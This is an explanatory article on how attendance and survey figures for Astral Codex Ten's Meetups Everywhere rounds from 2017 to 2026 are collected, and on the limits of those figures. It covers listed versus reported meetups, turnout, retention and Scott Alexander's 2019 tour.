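# Attendance and survey figures from Astral Codex Ten's Meetups Everywhere

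## What Meetups Everywhere is and how its numbers are collected

Meetups Everywhere is a recurring campaign in which the blogger Scott Alexander advertises meetups for his readers in many cities at once. Each season, or round, starts with a blog post listing times and places, and local volunteers hold the meetups over the following weeks. Alexander launched the campaign in 2017 on Slate Star Codex (SSC), his blog about psychiatry, social science, artificial intelligence and many other subjects. Since 2021 he has run it on the successor blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX).

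A coordinator, whom the blog calls the Meetups Czar, does most of the work between posts. Mingyuan held the job until January 2023. The blog introduced the successor as "Skyler from the Boston group", according to an archive entry titled *Skyler*. This is Skyler Crossman, who posts on the discussion forum LessWrong as Screwtape. Crossman wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that he keeps the spreadsheets, formats the announcements, handles reimbursements, advises organizers and deals with complaints too serious for the local hosts. In another comment there, he said that he also touches up the calls for organizers each year, so those first-person posts are mostly Alexander's writing, with a little of Crossman's.

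LessWrong's staff handle the technical side by hosting an event page for each meetup and a map of all the meetups. If an organizer has not made a page, the staff make it.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), many readers are vaguely interested in meetups but will not try one until Alexander makes "a big deal about it on the blog". Some who try one keep going, so he now advertises meetups twice a year. A local group that already meets regularly outside these rounds picks one of its ordinary meetings for him to advertise, and hosts are told in the call to expect more people than usual. For these groups, the turnout figures therefore describe their most publicized meetings and are a poor guide to usual attendance.

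### From the organizer form to the attendance sheet

Anyone who wanted to host a meetup in spring 2026, even in a city that had never had one, had until March 26 to fill in the organizer form with a place, date, time and contact address. They also said how excited they were about hosting, to help Alexander or Crossman choose if two people volunteered for the same city. Anyone who could fill in the form and turn up was qualified, and according to the call for organizers, an unenthusiastic host was better than none.

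Crossman checks by hand that each entry makes sense and then shows the city on a public list of sign-ups. As he described in *Feature proposal*, a LessWrong thread from autumn 2023, he next gathers the entries in his own spreadsheet, including those he receives by email, and runs two small programs on it. One produces the announcement text for Alexander to post, and the other produces a data file that the LessWrong team checks and uses to create the event pages.

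From that day on, the meetups are listed separately in the spreadsheet, the blog post and the LessWrong pages. The lists become inconsistent because organizers can edit their own LessWrong page and Crossman gets no notice when they do, so he usually misses a changed date or venue. He tries to keep at least the spreadsheet and the blog post consistent with each other.

The announcement tends to come out a few days late. The spring 2026 list was due around March 27 and went up on March 31. For fall 2025, the call for organizers (Astral Codex Ten, *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, 2025) gave August 24 as the approximate date for the list, and a message to a North Carolina group (Logan, *Meetups Everywhere 2025*, 2025) puts the announcement on August 29. The meetups are supposed to take place in April and May in the spring and in September and October in the fall, but a few do not. *Meetups Everywhere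 Spring 2026* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists the Berkeley meetup, one of two that Alexander provisionally planned to attend, for June 10, so a tally made at the end of May would have missed it.

At a meetup, the host brings a sign and people mostly talk. Some event pages ask for RSVPs, as *Dallas* (Ethan, 2025) does, but according to the announcement people can generally come without one, so RSVP counts don't measure attendance. Some hosts also put attendance figures in their listings, but these aren't results for the listed meetup. For example, the usual attendance of 10 to 30 in Sydney's spring 2026 entry describes earlier meetings.

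After each meetup, the host gets the organizer survey, a form for reporting how the meetup went and how many people came. In 2023 Crossman aimed to send it within a week of each meetup, which is one reason he wanted a spreadsheet he could sort by date. The headcounts go into the attendance sheet, a public spreadsheet of past turnout by city, and the next call for organizers links to it.

The sheet is a planning aid. Crossman told a reader on Astral Codex Ten that, for him, about half its purpose is to warn hosts in cities where few or no people are likely to come. The spring 2026 call also uses it this way, and suggests that hosts in those cities bring a friend or a book. Rough numbers are good enough for this, but less suitable for calculating a worldwide total, which people naturally want to do.

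### Listed, held and reported

There are three ways to count the meetups in a round. Listed cities are those with a meetup in the announcement, whether or not it took place. Meetups held are those where people met. Reported meetups are those whose organizer later told the coordinator that the event took place or how many people came.

Here is an invented round, small enough to follow by hand.

| Step | Cities |
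|---|---|
| In the announcement on the day it appears | 20 |
| Latecomers added afterwards | +2 |
| **Listed** | **22** |
| Organizer cancels | −2 |
| Organizer waits alone | −2 |
| **Held** | **18** |
| Organizer never returns the survey | −6 |
| **Reported** | **12** |

Suppose the 12 reports add up to 180 people, an average of 15 per reported meetup but only about 8 per listed city. If the six meetups whose organizers didn't report had the same average attendance, the total was 270. If they were much smaller, the total was closer to 180. A writer could publish any of these figures for the same round without making an arithmetic error.

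The listed count is the easiest to get and the one the blog advertises, as in its spring 2026 announcement of meetups "planned in over a hundred and eighty cities". The count grows after publication. During the fall 2025 round, Crossman wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he expected to keep adding latecomers for a couple of weeks. He thought they would draw somewhat fewer people because the email to subscribers had already gone out without them. The Las Vegas host had missed the deadline because of a vacation. The North Carolina group was missing because of what Logan called a clerical error, and Crossman added it later.

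Other active groups were missing because nobody had filled in the form. Denver's group met monthly but, by a member's account, "dropped the ball". In spring 2026 the first version of the list omitted San Francisco, and Crossman supposed that the monthly meetups there had petered out. A regular replied that they had not missed a month in years and had only stopped using the mailing list he was watching. San Francisco was then added. A city's absence from the announcement is therefore weak evidence that it has no group, and correct counts of the same post made a week apart can differ.

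Counting the headings in the post is also misleading, because some only redirect the reader. The spring 2026 list has a heading for Boston that points to Cambridge, and one for New York City that points to Manhattan and Brooklyn. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025) has a heading for Istanbul under the Middle East that contains only a note that Istanbul is in Europe.

Most people have in mind the number of meetups held, which nobody observes directly. Some listings are conditional. The Oklahoma City host for spring 2026 wrote that he would show up only if someone RSVPed. The Baghdad host had tried several times, met nobody, and asked people to contact him first so that he would have a reason to go. That spring, one reader complained about going to a meetup that wasn't happening because the published date had been a placeholder. The previous fall, another reader wrote from the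 Hyderabad venue that nobody was there.

It is also unclear what counts as a meetup. A commenter from Oklahoma suggested requiring at least two people, and said that by this standard the state had not really had one since 2021. Crossman agreed, and said roughly the same was true of Baghdad and Cape Coral, Florida. All three places were on the list. The invented round above uses the two-person standard, but it is not clear that the blog's own figures do. The fall 2025 call gives the previous spring's smallest attendance as one person, "just the organizer", while the spring 2026 call starts its historical range at zero. Perhaps some hosts count themselves and others do not. This hardly matters for a meetup of eighty, but over a hundred reports it could change the total by up to a hundred people.

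A meetup may take place without doing anything for the campaign's purpose. The Leipzig meetup in spring 2026 drew three regulars, out of 23 people in the group's chat, and no newcomers. It counts as held and would add three to the attendance total.

The figures include only meetups whose organizers report them, and many organizers don't. After the 2019 round, 30 meetups went unreported. It is hard to know whether these were smaller than the rest. Hosts may be less likely to report a meetup that nobody else attended, which would make the reported average too high, but hosts of large established groups may also not report because they are tired of filling out forms.

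The attendance sheet cannot settle this because, according to the fall 2025 call, a blank means either that the city had no meetup in the round or that the survey produced no headcount. In the invented round, a sheet with a row for each of the 22 cities would show 12 numbers and 10 blanks. Six of the blanks would be real meetups, two would be cancellations and two would be hosts who waited alone, and a reader could not tell them apart. Blanks should therefore not be averaged in as zeros.

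The recorded figures can also be wrong. A reader from Bloomington, Indiana, recalled hosting a meetup "a couple years ago" that nobody attended, but Crossman found a report of six people there in 2021. He asked which year the reader meant and said that he or his predecessor might have made a data error.

### One meetup per area

Deliberate filtering also distorts the numbers. The rule in the calls is one advertised meetup per city, but Crossman explained on Astral Codex Ten that he often filters the entries so that no two are within 30 to 60 minutes' travel of each other. He prefers one big meetup that everybody goes to over several small ones, and he applies this filter only to the advertised rounds. By autumn 2023 he had written software to check the distances.

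The explanation came up because a Londoner found the London meetup well organized but overwhelming, and wanted a smaller one on the southern edge of the city. Crossman advises people in that position to stand up at the big meetup and ask who would like to meet regularly closer to home. A group formed this way may thrive for years without appearing on the list of cities.

He makes exceptions to the rule when local people tell him the map is misleading. He was willing to add a second London-area meetup if readers there thought people would not travel to the first, and he is happy with separate entries for Manhattan, Long Island and New Jersey. The spring 2026 list also includes both of the neighboring cities of Sunnyvale and San Jose.

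The number of listed cities therefore understates local activity, especially in large metropolitan areas with many readers. The same filter probably raises turnout per meetup, since people who might have split between two venues go to one. If Crossman applied the filter more strictly one year, the number of cities would fall even if reader interest hadn't changed.

### Asking organizers and asking attendees

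Nearly all the attendance figures come from organizers, who are well placed to say whether a meetup happened and roughly how many people attended. They have more trouble with questions that require a longer memory. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019), Alexander wanted to compare turnout with each group's usual attendance, but many organizers had only a vague idea of the usual figure, and many others said their city had no usual group. He also asked about sign-up sheets for future meetups, but got little data because so many organizers took the question too literally.

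Organizers are an even weaker source on who attended. *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, an analysis of the 2017 round, had gender data from only five meetups. A host could guess attendees' ages but would not know how each person had heard of the event or whether they planned to return.

That information has to come from the attendees, through a separate survey. The fall 2025 and spring 2026 announcements both link to a feedback form for anyone who went. Some groups also send the survey out themselves. Crossman (2024), in *Post-ACX Everywhere Welcome!*, emailed it to the Boston group's mailing list two days after that spring's meetup, which had brought in some new sign-ups, and said that meetups all over the world were getting the same one.

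The attendee survey, by contrast, cannot measure turnout, because the number of replies is at best a minimum for the number of people who came. The people who reply are also the ones who saw the link and cared enough to follow it. Newcomers have a decent chance of being among them if the host collects email addresses and sends a reminder, as in Boston. Otherwise they have to find the link in the announcement, and someone who came once, felt out of place and left early seems unlikely to look for it.

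## The first rounds, 2017 and 2018

Before the first round, Alexander's latest reader survey had asked whether people wanted a meetup in their city. *SSC Meetup* (2017), the call for organizers he posted on Slate Star Codex on March 27, lists the 69 cities where at least ten people did, with a total of 2,305 people. New York had 195 of them, and the seven cities with a hundred or more had 40% of the total. Nearly half the cities had fewer than 20. Alexander predicted that only a quarter of the interested people would attend, and warned volunteers in the smaller cities that perhaps only one or two others would turn up.

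These counts were a little rough. A Danish reader who lived more than three hours from Copenhagen noticed that the city's count of 13 seemed to cover all of Denmark. Alexander replied that he had at first added people from nearby to cities that had eight or nine, then decided against it, and must have forgotten to reverse the change for Copenhagen. At least one Oxford resident had put down London because it was easy to get to and more likely to have enough readers for a meetup.

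### How many cities took part in 2017

A week later, Alexander published the times and places in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere* (2017), with meetups scheduled "in 62 cities in 16 countries". The main source for what happened next is the analysis *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, which Mingyuan wrote and published on May 13, 2017, according to LessWrong's index *Meetups & Local Communities*. She was the contact for that spring's Chicago meetup and credited the idea of collecting the data to a reader who posts as deluks917.

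Mingyuan wrote that the round took place in 65 cities in 16 countries, from April 4 through May 20. Nine of the 69 cities on the interest list had not held meetups, and 5 cities outside the list had. That makes 65, so the figure seems to be a count of meetups held.

The figure of 65 is probably closer to a count of listed cities. Alexander's announcement leaves out ten of the 69 but includes five others (Amsterdam, Budapest, Fullerton, Istanbul and Miami), for a total of 64. The number held could be 65 only if all of those meetups went ahead and another city joined late. Some meetups had yet to happen when the analysis came out, according to a note at its end, and Minneapolis was due to meet a week later.

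The number of countries is also doubtful. The 64 cities are in 19 countries by a hand count, but Mingyuan gives 16. Alexander gives the same figure as Mingyuan, so she may have taken it from his post.

### Turnout

Mingyuan had information from 43 meetups. Attendance ranged from 3 to about 50, with a mean of 16.7. She gave no total, but if all 43 reports included a headcount, the mean implies about 718 people.

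Attendance at the other 22 meetups can only be guessed. If they had matched the mean, the total would be about 1,086, and if they had drawn half as many people each, about 900. These totals are calculated from the published mean and do not appear in the analysis. Mingyuan thought there was probably some selection bias and speculated that the less successful meetups were missing. If so, 1,086 is too high. Some of the 22 may not have met at all, so the total could be below 900.

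Mean turnout was 48% of the people who had expressed interest, about twice what Alexander had expected. Turnout ranged from 12% to 100% across cities. The median was 45%, so a few very successful meetups do not explain the average.

This average gives large and small cities equal weight. Since the biggest meetup had about 50 people, New York cannot have drawn much more than a quarter of its 195, if it was among the 43. Boston and San Francisco would have reached about a third at best, so smaller cities must have pulled the average up. Dividing total attendance by the 2,305 people who had expressed interest gives a wider range, from 31% if 718 people attended to 47% if 1,086 did. Alexander's figure of a quarter was too low in either case.

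Some of the people who came had not said in the survey that they were interested. Several organizers mentioned non-readers brought by friends, or people who had only recently discovered the blog. Amsterdam, which had too few interested readers to make the list, drew eight people. A turnout of 100% therefore means that as many people came as had expressed interest in the survey, but not necessarily the same people.

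Alexander repeated his forecast that usually only about a quarter of interested people attend, both in the 2018 call for organizers on Slate Star Codex and in the blog's *Meetups Everywhere 2019* (2019). A commenter from Austin pointed out in 2018 that about 40 people had come there the year before, compared with 43 who had expressed interest, and told hosts to find venues with enough room. In 2017 one private house and one restaurant had been too small. Still, a low forecast is probably better for a first-time host in a small city, who can cope with a crowded café more easily than with an empty one.

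### Who came

The five meetups with gender data ranged from 78% to 100% male. If they were of average size, about 84 people attended them in total. At a meetup of 17, replacing one man with a woman lowers the male share by six percentage points, so the range is weak evidence of differences between cities. Mingyuan judged the ratio roughly representative of the blog's readers, but did not give the readers' ratio from the 2017 survey for comparison.

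Most attendees were aged about 20 to 35, which she called consistent with the reader survey's mean age of 30.6. It is, but the comparison is weak because a group mostly in that range could easily have a mean age of 27 or 34. The analysis also doesn't give the number of meetups the age estimate is based on.

Nobody collected figures on ethnicity. The subject came up in the comments on the Slate Star Codex announcement, when a reader complained that the Philadelphia host planned to ask, as an icebreaker, why most attendees were white men. Mingyuan, who described herself as Asian, thought the question was a bad idea. She added that everyone else who had attended the meetup she organized was a white man.

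There are only anecdotes about attendees' politics. In 2018 a reader asked whether people at meetups had the same leanings as the blog's comment section. A Canberra attendee replied that the previous group had been fairly far left and that he was the outlier on the right. A reader who had been to meetups in the UK remembered mostly moderate liberals and polite discussion. Another had been wary of meetups since sitting in a crowded coffee shop while somebody defended the white nationalist Richard Spencer at length.

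### Whether people came back

Of the 43 meetups in the 2017 data, 25 had at least tentative plans to meet again. Almost every organizer, including those with tiny meetups, said attendees were interested, but according to Mingyuan few had concrete plans.

The only figures on whether newcomers returned come from two established groups. Both reported very low retention, with at most 17% of newcomers coming to the next meeting. Some established groups gained as many as 20 new people from the announcement, and at that rate about three of the 20 would return. Two groups are too few to generalize from, and retention may differ in new groups, where newcomers don't have to join an existing circle of regulars but may have no second meeting to attend.

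In the summer of 2018, Alexander recalled that "a couple of the meetup groups stuck around or reported permanent spikes in membership". That is far fewer than 25, though he does not seem to have counted systematically. Comments on the 2018 call described mixed results. Boston's regular meetup was on hiatus, interest in Wellington had trailed off, and the Amsterdam group had become small, but the Washington group was meeting at least monthly with 15 to 20 people. Miami's group was still going in 2019, after about two years, with three or four people at a typical meeting.

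### The worry about existing groups

About a fifth of the 2017 meetups belonged to existing groups for LessWrong readers or for "rationalists", the wider community interested in reasoning better. Alexander marks 14 of these in his list. Some gained many newcomers, and others had none.

Mingyuan was concerned that such groups might not suit the blog's ordinary readers. In the 2017 reader survey, 50% of respondents said they did not identify with LessWrong, and 54% did not identify with effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. One organizer feared that rationalists with a shared background would outnumber everybody else and dominate the conversation, making new fans of the blog less likely to take part. Another thought that frequent meetups would attract mostly hardcore fans, who would form a community that appealed less to outsiders, while rarer meetups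 would draw a larger and more varied crowd.

The low retention at the two established groups fits this worry, but it could also mean that most people who try a meetup are satisfied with one. Several organizers did have trouble with large gaps in knowledge between longtime community members and people who had just found the blog. But Alexander had noted in the 2017 call that most people who wanted a Slate Star Codex meetup were willing to settle for a general rationalist one. Mingyuan also recognized that separate groups in a small city might each have too few members to function.

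In 2017, Alexander mostly accepted volunteers first come, first served. For 2018, he gave priority to people he knew well, experienced organizers and especially established groups, whether they were for his blog, LessWrong or effective altruism. Groups for the blog and for LessWrong could coexist in the same city. Philadelphia had a regular LessWrong group, but a reader who had just moved there from Amsterdam hosted the city's advertised meetup in 2018. The reader knew little about LessWrong but had enjoyed discussing particular posts from the blog, and a year later was co-hosting a Slate Star Codex group in the city.

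### Seventy-seven cities or eighty-five

Two published sources give different sizes for the 2018 round. Prophet (2018), in *SSC Meetups 2018*, an episode of the podcast version of the blog, gave 77 cities and one ship in 23 countries. The announcement itself, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2018* (2018), now gives 85 cities and one ship in 25 countries, and Alexander repeated the figure of 85 in 2019. The podcast notes, dated August 9, preserve the first wording of the post, which he kept editing. He had asked readers to submit new meetups in the comments, where volunteers offered Columbus, Chennai and Atlanta, and all three are on the list. The ship was the USS *Iowa*, a battleship museum in Los Angeles.

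The list below that opening sentence has 87 cities, not 85, in 26 countries, presumably because Alexander added a few more without updating the sentence.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, first wording of the 2018 post | – | 77 |
| Cities, opening of the post as it now stands | 62 | 85 |
| Cities in the list, counted by hand | 64 | 87 |
| Countries, opening of the post as it now stands | 16 | 25 |
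| Countries in the list, counted by hand | 19 | 26 |
| Cities, as Alexander recalled them the next year | 60 | 85 |

The list grew by a little over a third when counted the same way in both years. Comparing the first 2018 figure with the 2017 figure of 62 would give growth of only 24%.

The number of the 87 meetups that took place is unknown, and nobody seems to have published a 2018 counterpart to Mingyuan's analysis. The list still includes Escazú, Costa Rica, where the organizer wrote that he would cancel unless somebody contacted him by the next day, because the only person who had contacted him so far would be out of the country. In Vancouver, a reader walked around the central library looking for the meetup and gave up without learning whether it had happened.

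A few hosts and attendees mentioned turnout in comments. Ottawa had 12 people, double its usual 6. Miami had 5. Northampton, a Massachusetts town of about 30,000, had 12, though its organizer had expected 3 to 5. People are more likely to post about a meetup that went well, so these numbers don't show the average turnout. A turnout rate would also be hard to calculate, because Alexander reused the 2017 interest counts and merged a few nearby cities.

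Some of the new groups lasted. By the 2019 call, the Northampton group was regularly getting six or more people. Lexington, Kentucky, had a small group that met about once a month. It had started when a reader asked in the 2018 comments whether anyone was there.

### Mingyuan's survey of attendees

After coordinating the 2018 round, Mingyuan posted *If you've attended LW/SSC meetups, please take this survey!* on LessWrong. She had a grant from the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism to coordinate the blog's meetups. In the announcement, she mentions coordinating only the 2018 round, so it probably dates from before autumn 2019. Slate Star Codex reported that she sent out a separate survey, about individual meetups, after the 2019 round.

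Mingyuan wanted to use the survey to learn about the state of meetups around the world and what a global coordinator could do to help them. Her announcement did not list the questions. The survey carried the Slate Star Codex name, but she was just as interested in LessWrong and effective altruism groups. It was for people who had already been to a meetup, so respondents could describe meetups but not explain why other readers stayed away. The original title had not made clear who the survey was for, and she changed it at the suggestion of a reader who had started filling it in before finding out.

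She decided against releasing the individual answers because they would make it too easy to identify people and she had forgotten to ask for permission. She planned to publish aggregate statistics and lessons learned, but none can be found. The LessWrong index of meetup posts lists several of her other pieces but no results from this survey, though the index is clearly incomplete, since it also omits the survey announcement. In *Meetup Theorizing*, an introduction to her writing on the subject, she mentioned having surveyed and interviewed organizers from all over the world, but gave no figures.

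## The 2019 round and Alexander's tour

In *SSC Meetups 2019* (2019), the Slate Star Codex post listing that round's times and places, Alexander asked hosts to count attendees and bring a sign-up sheet for future meetups. He toured the United States in late September and early October, attending as many of the meetups as he could. In late November he published a retrospective on Slate Star Codex with figures that Mingyuan had collected from organizers. She had 81 reports, up from 43 in 2017.

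### Eighty-one reports from 111 cities

The announcement lists 111 cities, up from 87 the year before by the same hand count. Eighty-one organizers confirmed that their meetups took place. Alexander didn't know whether the other 30 had, so he put the total between 81 and 111.

Nearly half of the missing 30 could be meetups that had no organizer to fill in a form. In 14 of the listed cities, from Brighton to Singapore, nobody had volunteered to host. Mingyuan suspected that these cities had interested readers anyway, so she chose a time and a public place for each, usually a café. The announcement advised people to arrive on time and wear something blue so that they could find each other.

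At least one of these meetups went ahead, in the basement of the student union in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois. One attendee reported that seven people came, and described a pleasant afternoon but only lukewarm interest in meeting again.

On the other hand, the meetups that organizers did report include one in Medellín with one person and one in Montreal with none, although Montreal's venue could hold 30 and 16 readers there had expressed interest in the 2017 survey. The Medellín host said in the comments that he had enjoyed himself and that another reader in the city got in touch a couple of weeks later. The attendance figure doesn't include that reader, who found him through the listing.

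### A few very large meetups

Organizers reported 1,476 attendees in total, a mean of about 18 per reported meetup. This is slightly more than the 2017 mean of 16.7 that Mingyuan gave in *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*.

Most meetups were much smaller than the mean. In Alexander's histogram, about 20 had up to five people, about 30 had between five and ten, and the remaining 30 or so had more than ten. The median is therefore between five and ten. The 50 smaller meetups had at most about 400 people in total, so the 30 larger ones had more than 70% of all attendees.

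Boston had 140 people, New York 120 and Berkeley 105. These three meetups, all stops on Alexander's tour, made up a quarter of the worldwide total, and without them the mean falls from 18 to about 14. Outside the United States, Tel Aviv had 25 people, Bangalore and Oslo had nine each, and Seoul had four. A first-time host should have expected a typical turnout of about eight people.

The largest figures are also the roughest. While still on tour, Alexander told organizers in Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 137.25* to prepare for 50 to 100 people or more at the next five stops. In the previous open thread, he had listed attendance as "~140" in Boston and "~120" in New York. The retrospective repeats these numbers without the approximation signs. An error of 20 in the Boston figure would affect the total more than leaving out two typical meetups.

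The total also omits the 30 unreported meetups. If all of them took place and drew eight people each, it would rise to about 1,700. At the mean of 18 each, it would be about 2,000, but that is probably too high, since the mean includes the crowds Alexander drew and many of the missing meetups had no host. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) linked to the figures for individual cities, which were still available then.

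### Turnout compared with usual attendance

Alexander wanted to know whether the round had brought more people to meetups. He compared each city's turnout with its usual attendance, and did the same for the number of new names on mailing lists.

| | Tour meetups | Other meetups | All meetups with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout, as a multiple of usual attendance | 6.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| New names, as a share of usual attendance | 170% | 58% | 77% |

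The overall multiple of 2.3 depends heavily on the tour. If it is a simple average over cities, about one in six of the cities with data must have been tour stops, and those stops account for about 60% of the increase over usual attendance. For a host Alexander won't visit, 1.6 is a better guide. It means three extra people for a group that usually gets five.

Both multiples depend on organizers' estimates of usual attendance, which were often vague, and in small groups a slight error changes the multiple a lot. If eight people came, remembering the usual number as three instead of four raises the multiple from 2 to 2.7. The comparison also leaves out cities where nobody had been meeting before, and the round may have mattered most there.

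Alexander's presence surely drew more people, as he had hoped. Mingyuan advised a reader who disliked crowds to avoid the Berkeley meetup because Alexander's attendance always drew one. But the tour cities also differed from the others in several ways, so his presence may not explain the whole gap between 6.1 and 1.6.

Alexander chose which meetups to visit. In the call for organizers on Slate Star Codex, he planned 12 stops in "especially promising cities", and he later said that he had deliberately gone to the biggest meetups. His schedule included five of the seven cities with the highest interest counts on Slate Star Codex: New York, Boston, Seattle, Chicago and Washington. The other two were London and San Francisco, which is close to Berkeley. Fairbanks, Alaska, was the exception among the stops, with too few interested readers to make the list.

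Choosing big cities doesn't automatically raise the multiple, because their usual attendance may also be high, but they do have more readers who never come to an ordinary meeting. If New York's multiple was near the tour average, its usual attendance was about 20, a tenth of its interested readers. A well-advertised event could attract many of the others, whoever the guest is. A town with eight readers, five of whom already meet, can't increase its turnout sixfold.

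The tour meetups also got more publicity. Most cities had an entry in a very long list, while Alexander announced tour stops in separate posts, so many that he apologized for "spamming" his readers. His post about Washington also promised other guests, including the economics blogger Alex Tabarrok. Advertising may also explain much of the increase at meetups outside the tour. One commenter on the retrospective thought these meetups would obviously draw more people, since he saw their times on the blog but missed meetups that groups announced on Facebook.

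Tour meetups may also have drawn some people away from meetups in other cities. The listings for Los Angeles and San Diego suggested going to the Orange County meetup to meet Alexander, and a reader who was going to be in New York asked about coming down to Philadelphia. Anyone who went to a tour stop instead of the local meetup raised attendance at the first and lowered it at the second, which widened the gap between them.

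Alexander did not design his tour as an experiment, so the 6.1 is best read as the combined effect of his presence, the extra announcements and the choice of cities. A cleaner test of the effect of his presence would have been to list promising cities, visit a random half of them and give all of them the same publicity.

### New names on mailing lists

Alexander also used mailing-list signups to gauge whether people might come back. In the 40 meetups with usable data, signups averaged 77% of the group's usual attendance, a figure he called "implausibly large". He questioned whether one event could have nearly doubled attendance at groups around the world, and said he didn't know how many of the people who signed up would start attending regularly.

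The total was only 339 names, partly because some organizers had no list or didn't report one. Their attendees still count toward the 1,476, so 23% (339 divided by 1,476) isn't the share of people who signed up when they had the chance.

The other reason is that, as with the 2017 turnout rate, the average gives a tiny group as much weight as a large one. Suppose a group of two regulars and a group of 20 each get four new names. Their gains are 200% and 20%, which average 110%, but together they added eight names to 22 regulars, a gain of 36%. Spread over 40 meetups, 339 names would be eight or nine each, which sounds much less dramatic than 77%.

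Even that may overstate the gain in a typical city. For the averages to be consistent, about seven of the 40 meetups must have been tour stops. If those seven usually drew about 20 people each, roughly what Washington reported in 2018, a 170% gain would have added about 240 names. The other 33 meetups would then have gained about a hundred names between them, or three each. The usual attendance is a guess, but a few tour stops could have supplied most of the added names.

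Usual attendance is also an odd baseline for measuring a mailing list's growth. One organizer pointed out that his group had about 80 people on its list, of whom 20 to 30 came to a typical meetup. Twenty new names would lengthen that list by 25% but count as a gain of 67% to 100% by Alexander's measure. Most people on such lists don't come to any given meeting, and there is no reason to expect new people to attend more often.

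The little evidence on retention from 2017 also supports this. If the 339 returned at the highest rate reported in 2017, 17%, fewer than 60 people worldwide would have come back. People who write down an email address are presumably keener than the average newcomer, so the true number could well be higher.

Alexander expected to survey the organizers again the next year and hoped they could tell him how many people had stayed. That follow-up doesn't seem to have happened, at least not publicly, and no published result shows what became of the people who signed up in 2019. There was no round in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021) calls the American tour "last time" and announces mostly European travels. The next survey on record came after the 2021 round, when Alexander used Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 196* to relay Mingyuan's request for feedback from organizers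 and attendees.

### Why people came, and who organized

In his announcements of the tour meetups, Alexander included a sentence telling readers to come even if they felt awkward, weren't "the typical SSC reader" or worried that people wouldn't like them. He said "so many people" told him they had come only because of that sentence, and he recommended that anyone organizing any kind of meetup include one like it, provided it was true.

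This is Alexander's impression from conversations, and he gave no count. He talked to most people for about three minutes each, and only at the meetups he visited. Still, the evidence is unusually direct, since people repeatedly volunteered the same reason. It can't show how much the sentence raised turnout, because the list of all 111 cities had a similar message, which left no meetups without one for comparison.

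A welcoming announcement also isn't enough if newcomers feel left out at the meetup. One first-time attendee found himself at a regular LessWrong meeting under another name. A few people gave a short lecture and played a word game while everyone else watched, and he felt out of place and didn't plan to return. Organizers had worried about this in 2017. Alexander advised getting people away from tables, where they talked only to the three or four people nearest them.

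The retrospective also reports that the ratio of women to men among respondents to the organizer survey was almost twice the ratio in the blog's reader survey. This figure covers organizers, not attendees. It comes from counts, but Alexander published neither ratio. Doubling a low ratio still leaves a large majority of men. If readers were one woman to nine men, for example, organizers would be about two to nine, or 18% women.

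The reader survey is more reliable than the organizer survey because its sample is much larger. About 8,200 people took the 2019 reader survey, after subtracting 5,000 that Slate Star Codex attributed to a display bug, while the organizer survey had around 81 responses. In the example above, doubling the ratio would mean about 15 women among the 81 organizers instead of eight, so a difference of seven people could account for the whole finding.

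Alexander added, again as an impression from a handful of cities, that when he asked for a volunteer to start a regular group in a city without one, a woman usually came forward. He speculated that the community was short of social initiative and that women in it had more. A commenter suggested instead that people who enjoy organizing may take on a meetup even if they are only moderately interested in the blog, while its keenest readers would rather just attend.

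Another commenter's city had one attendee when he organized, 11 when a woman did and five when a man did again. Some readers took this as a sign that a woman's name makes a meetup more inviting, but one of them noticed that she had used a pseudonym that didn't look like a person's name, so her name can't have drawn people.

### Outreach for effective altruism

Buck Shlegeris and a few other effective altruists from the San Francisco Bay Area joined Alexander for part of the tour. In *"EA residencies" as an outreach activity* (2019), Shlegeris wrote that their first aim was to meet promising people at the meetups and bring them into the movement's "recruiting pipeline". They also wanted to spend time with newer members, such as those in student groups, and visit committed members who were still studying or working elsewhere. He thought conversation could answer the particular doubts of people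 who had read the usual arguments and remained unconvinced.

He wrote briefly that the results mostly matched his predictions, but he called this his impression and gave no number of people met, persuaded or recruited. Most of the post proposes a better way to do this kind of outreach. The group had spent less than 24 hours in each city and missed anyone who was busy that day, so he suggested that an experienced member instead work from another region for about a month and meet people in the evenings. An organizer of Yale's student group agreed that the visit was rushed. She recalled that most of the visitors left after about an hour, and that several members who would have benefited from meeting them weren't free at the time.

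## The rounds from 2021 to 2026

Alexander skipped 2020 and was unsure about holding a round in 2021. He explained his decision to go ahead in that summer's call for organizers, *(Outdoor, Careful) Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021). Recent surveys showed that 97% of the blog's American readers were vaccinated. The risk calculator MicroCovid estimated a 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500 chance of catching COVID at a two-hour outdoor meeting of vaccinated people. He expected 500 to 1,000 people to take part worldwide, which by his figures would cause 0.1 to 0.4 cases in total. He asked hosts to meet outdoors, said he would request that only vaccinated people attend, and recommended against meetups in Australia.

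Nobody seems to have published a total for the round to check the forecast against, but the forecast looks low. Volunteers signed up in 170 cities, which would have drawn more than 2,200 people at the 2019 average of about 13 reported attendees per listed city. Alexander made his forecast before he knew how many cities would take part, and he had good reason to think the pandemic would keep people away.

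The list of times and places on Astral Codex Ten included Lusk, Wyoming, which has 1,526 residents. It also included an online meetup and one in Lund, Sweden, with no date yet. Alexander planned to attend about 15 of the meetups, four in the United States and the rest in Europe. He later added a notice that someone at the Salt Lake City meetup might have had COVID and offered to list any other cases he heard about, but the notice includes no others.

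### Two rounds a year

Alexander added a spring round in 2022. According to *Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities*, many readers want to go to only a few meetups a year, and to the same big ones as everybody else who feels that way. The fall meetup had given them a Schelling point, a choice people make without consulting each other because each expects the others to make it too. The spring meetup was for those willing to go twice a year.

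The table covers every round since 2017. The city counts are all of listed cities.

| Round | Listed cities | Published turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 62 stated, 64 by hand count | mean of 16.7 at 43 reported meetups |
| 2018 | 85 stated (77 at first), 87 by hand count | none |
| 2019 | 111 by hand count | 1,476 people at 81 reported meetups |
| 2020 | no round | – |
| Fall 2021 | 170 stated | no total |
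| Spring 2022 | 70 in the title, at least 78 by hand count | no total |
| Fall 2022 | 205 stated | no total |
| Spring 2023 | "over eighty" stated | no total |
| Fall 2023 | 183 stated (169 at first) | no total |
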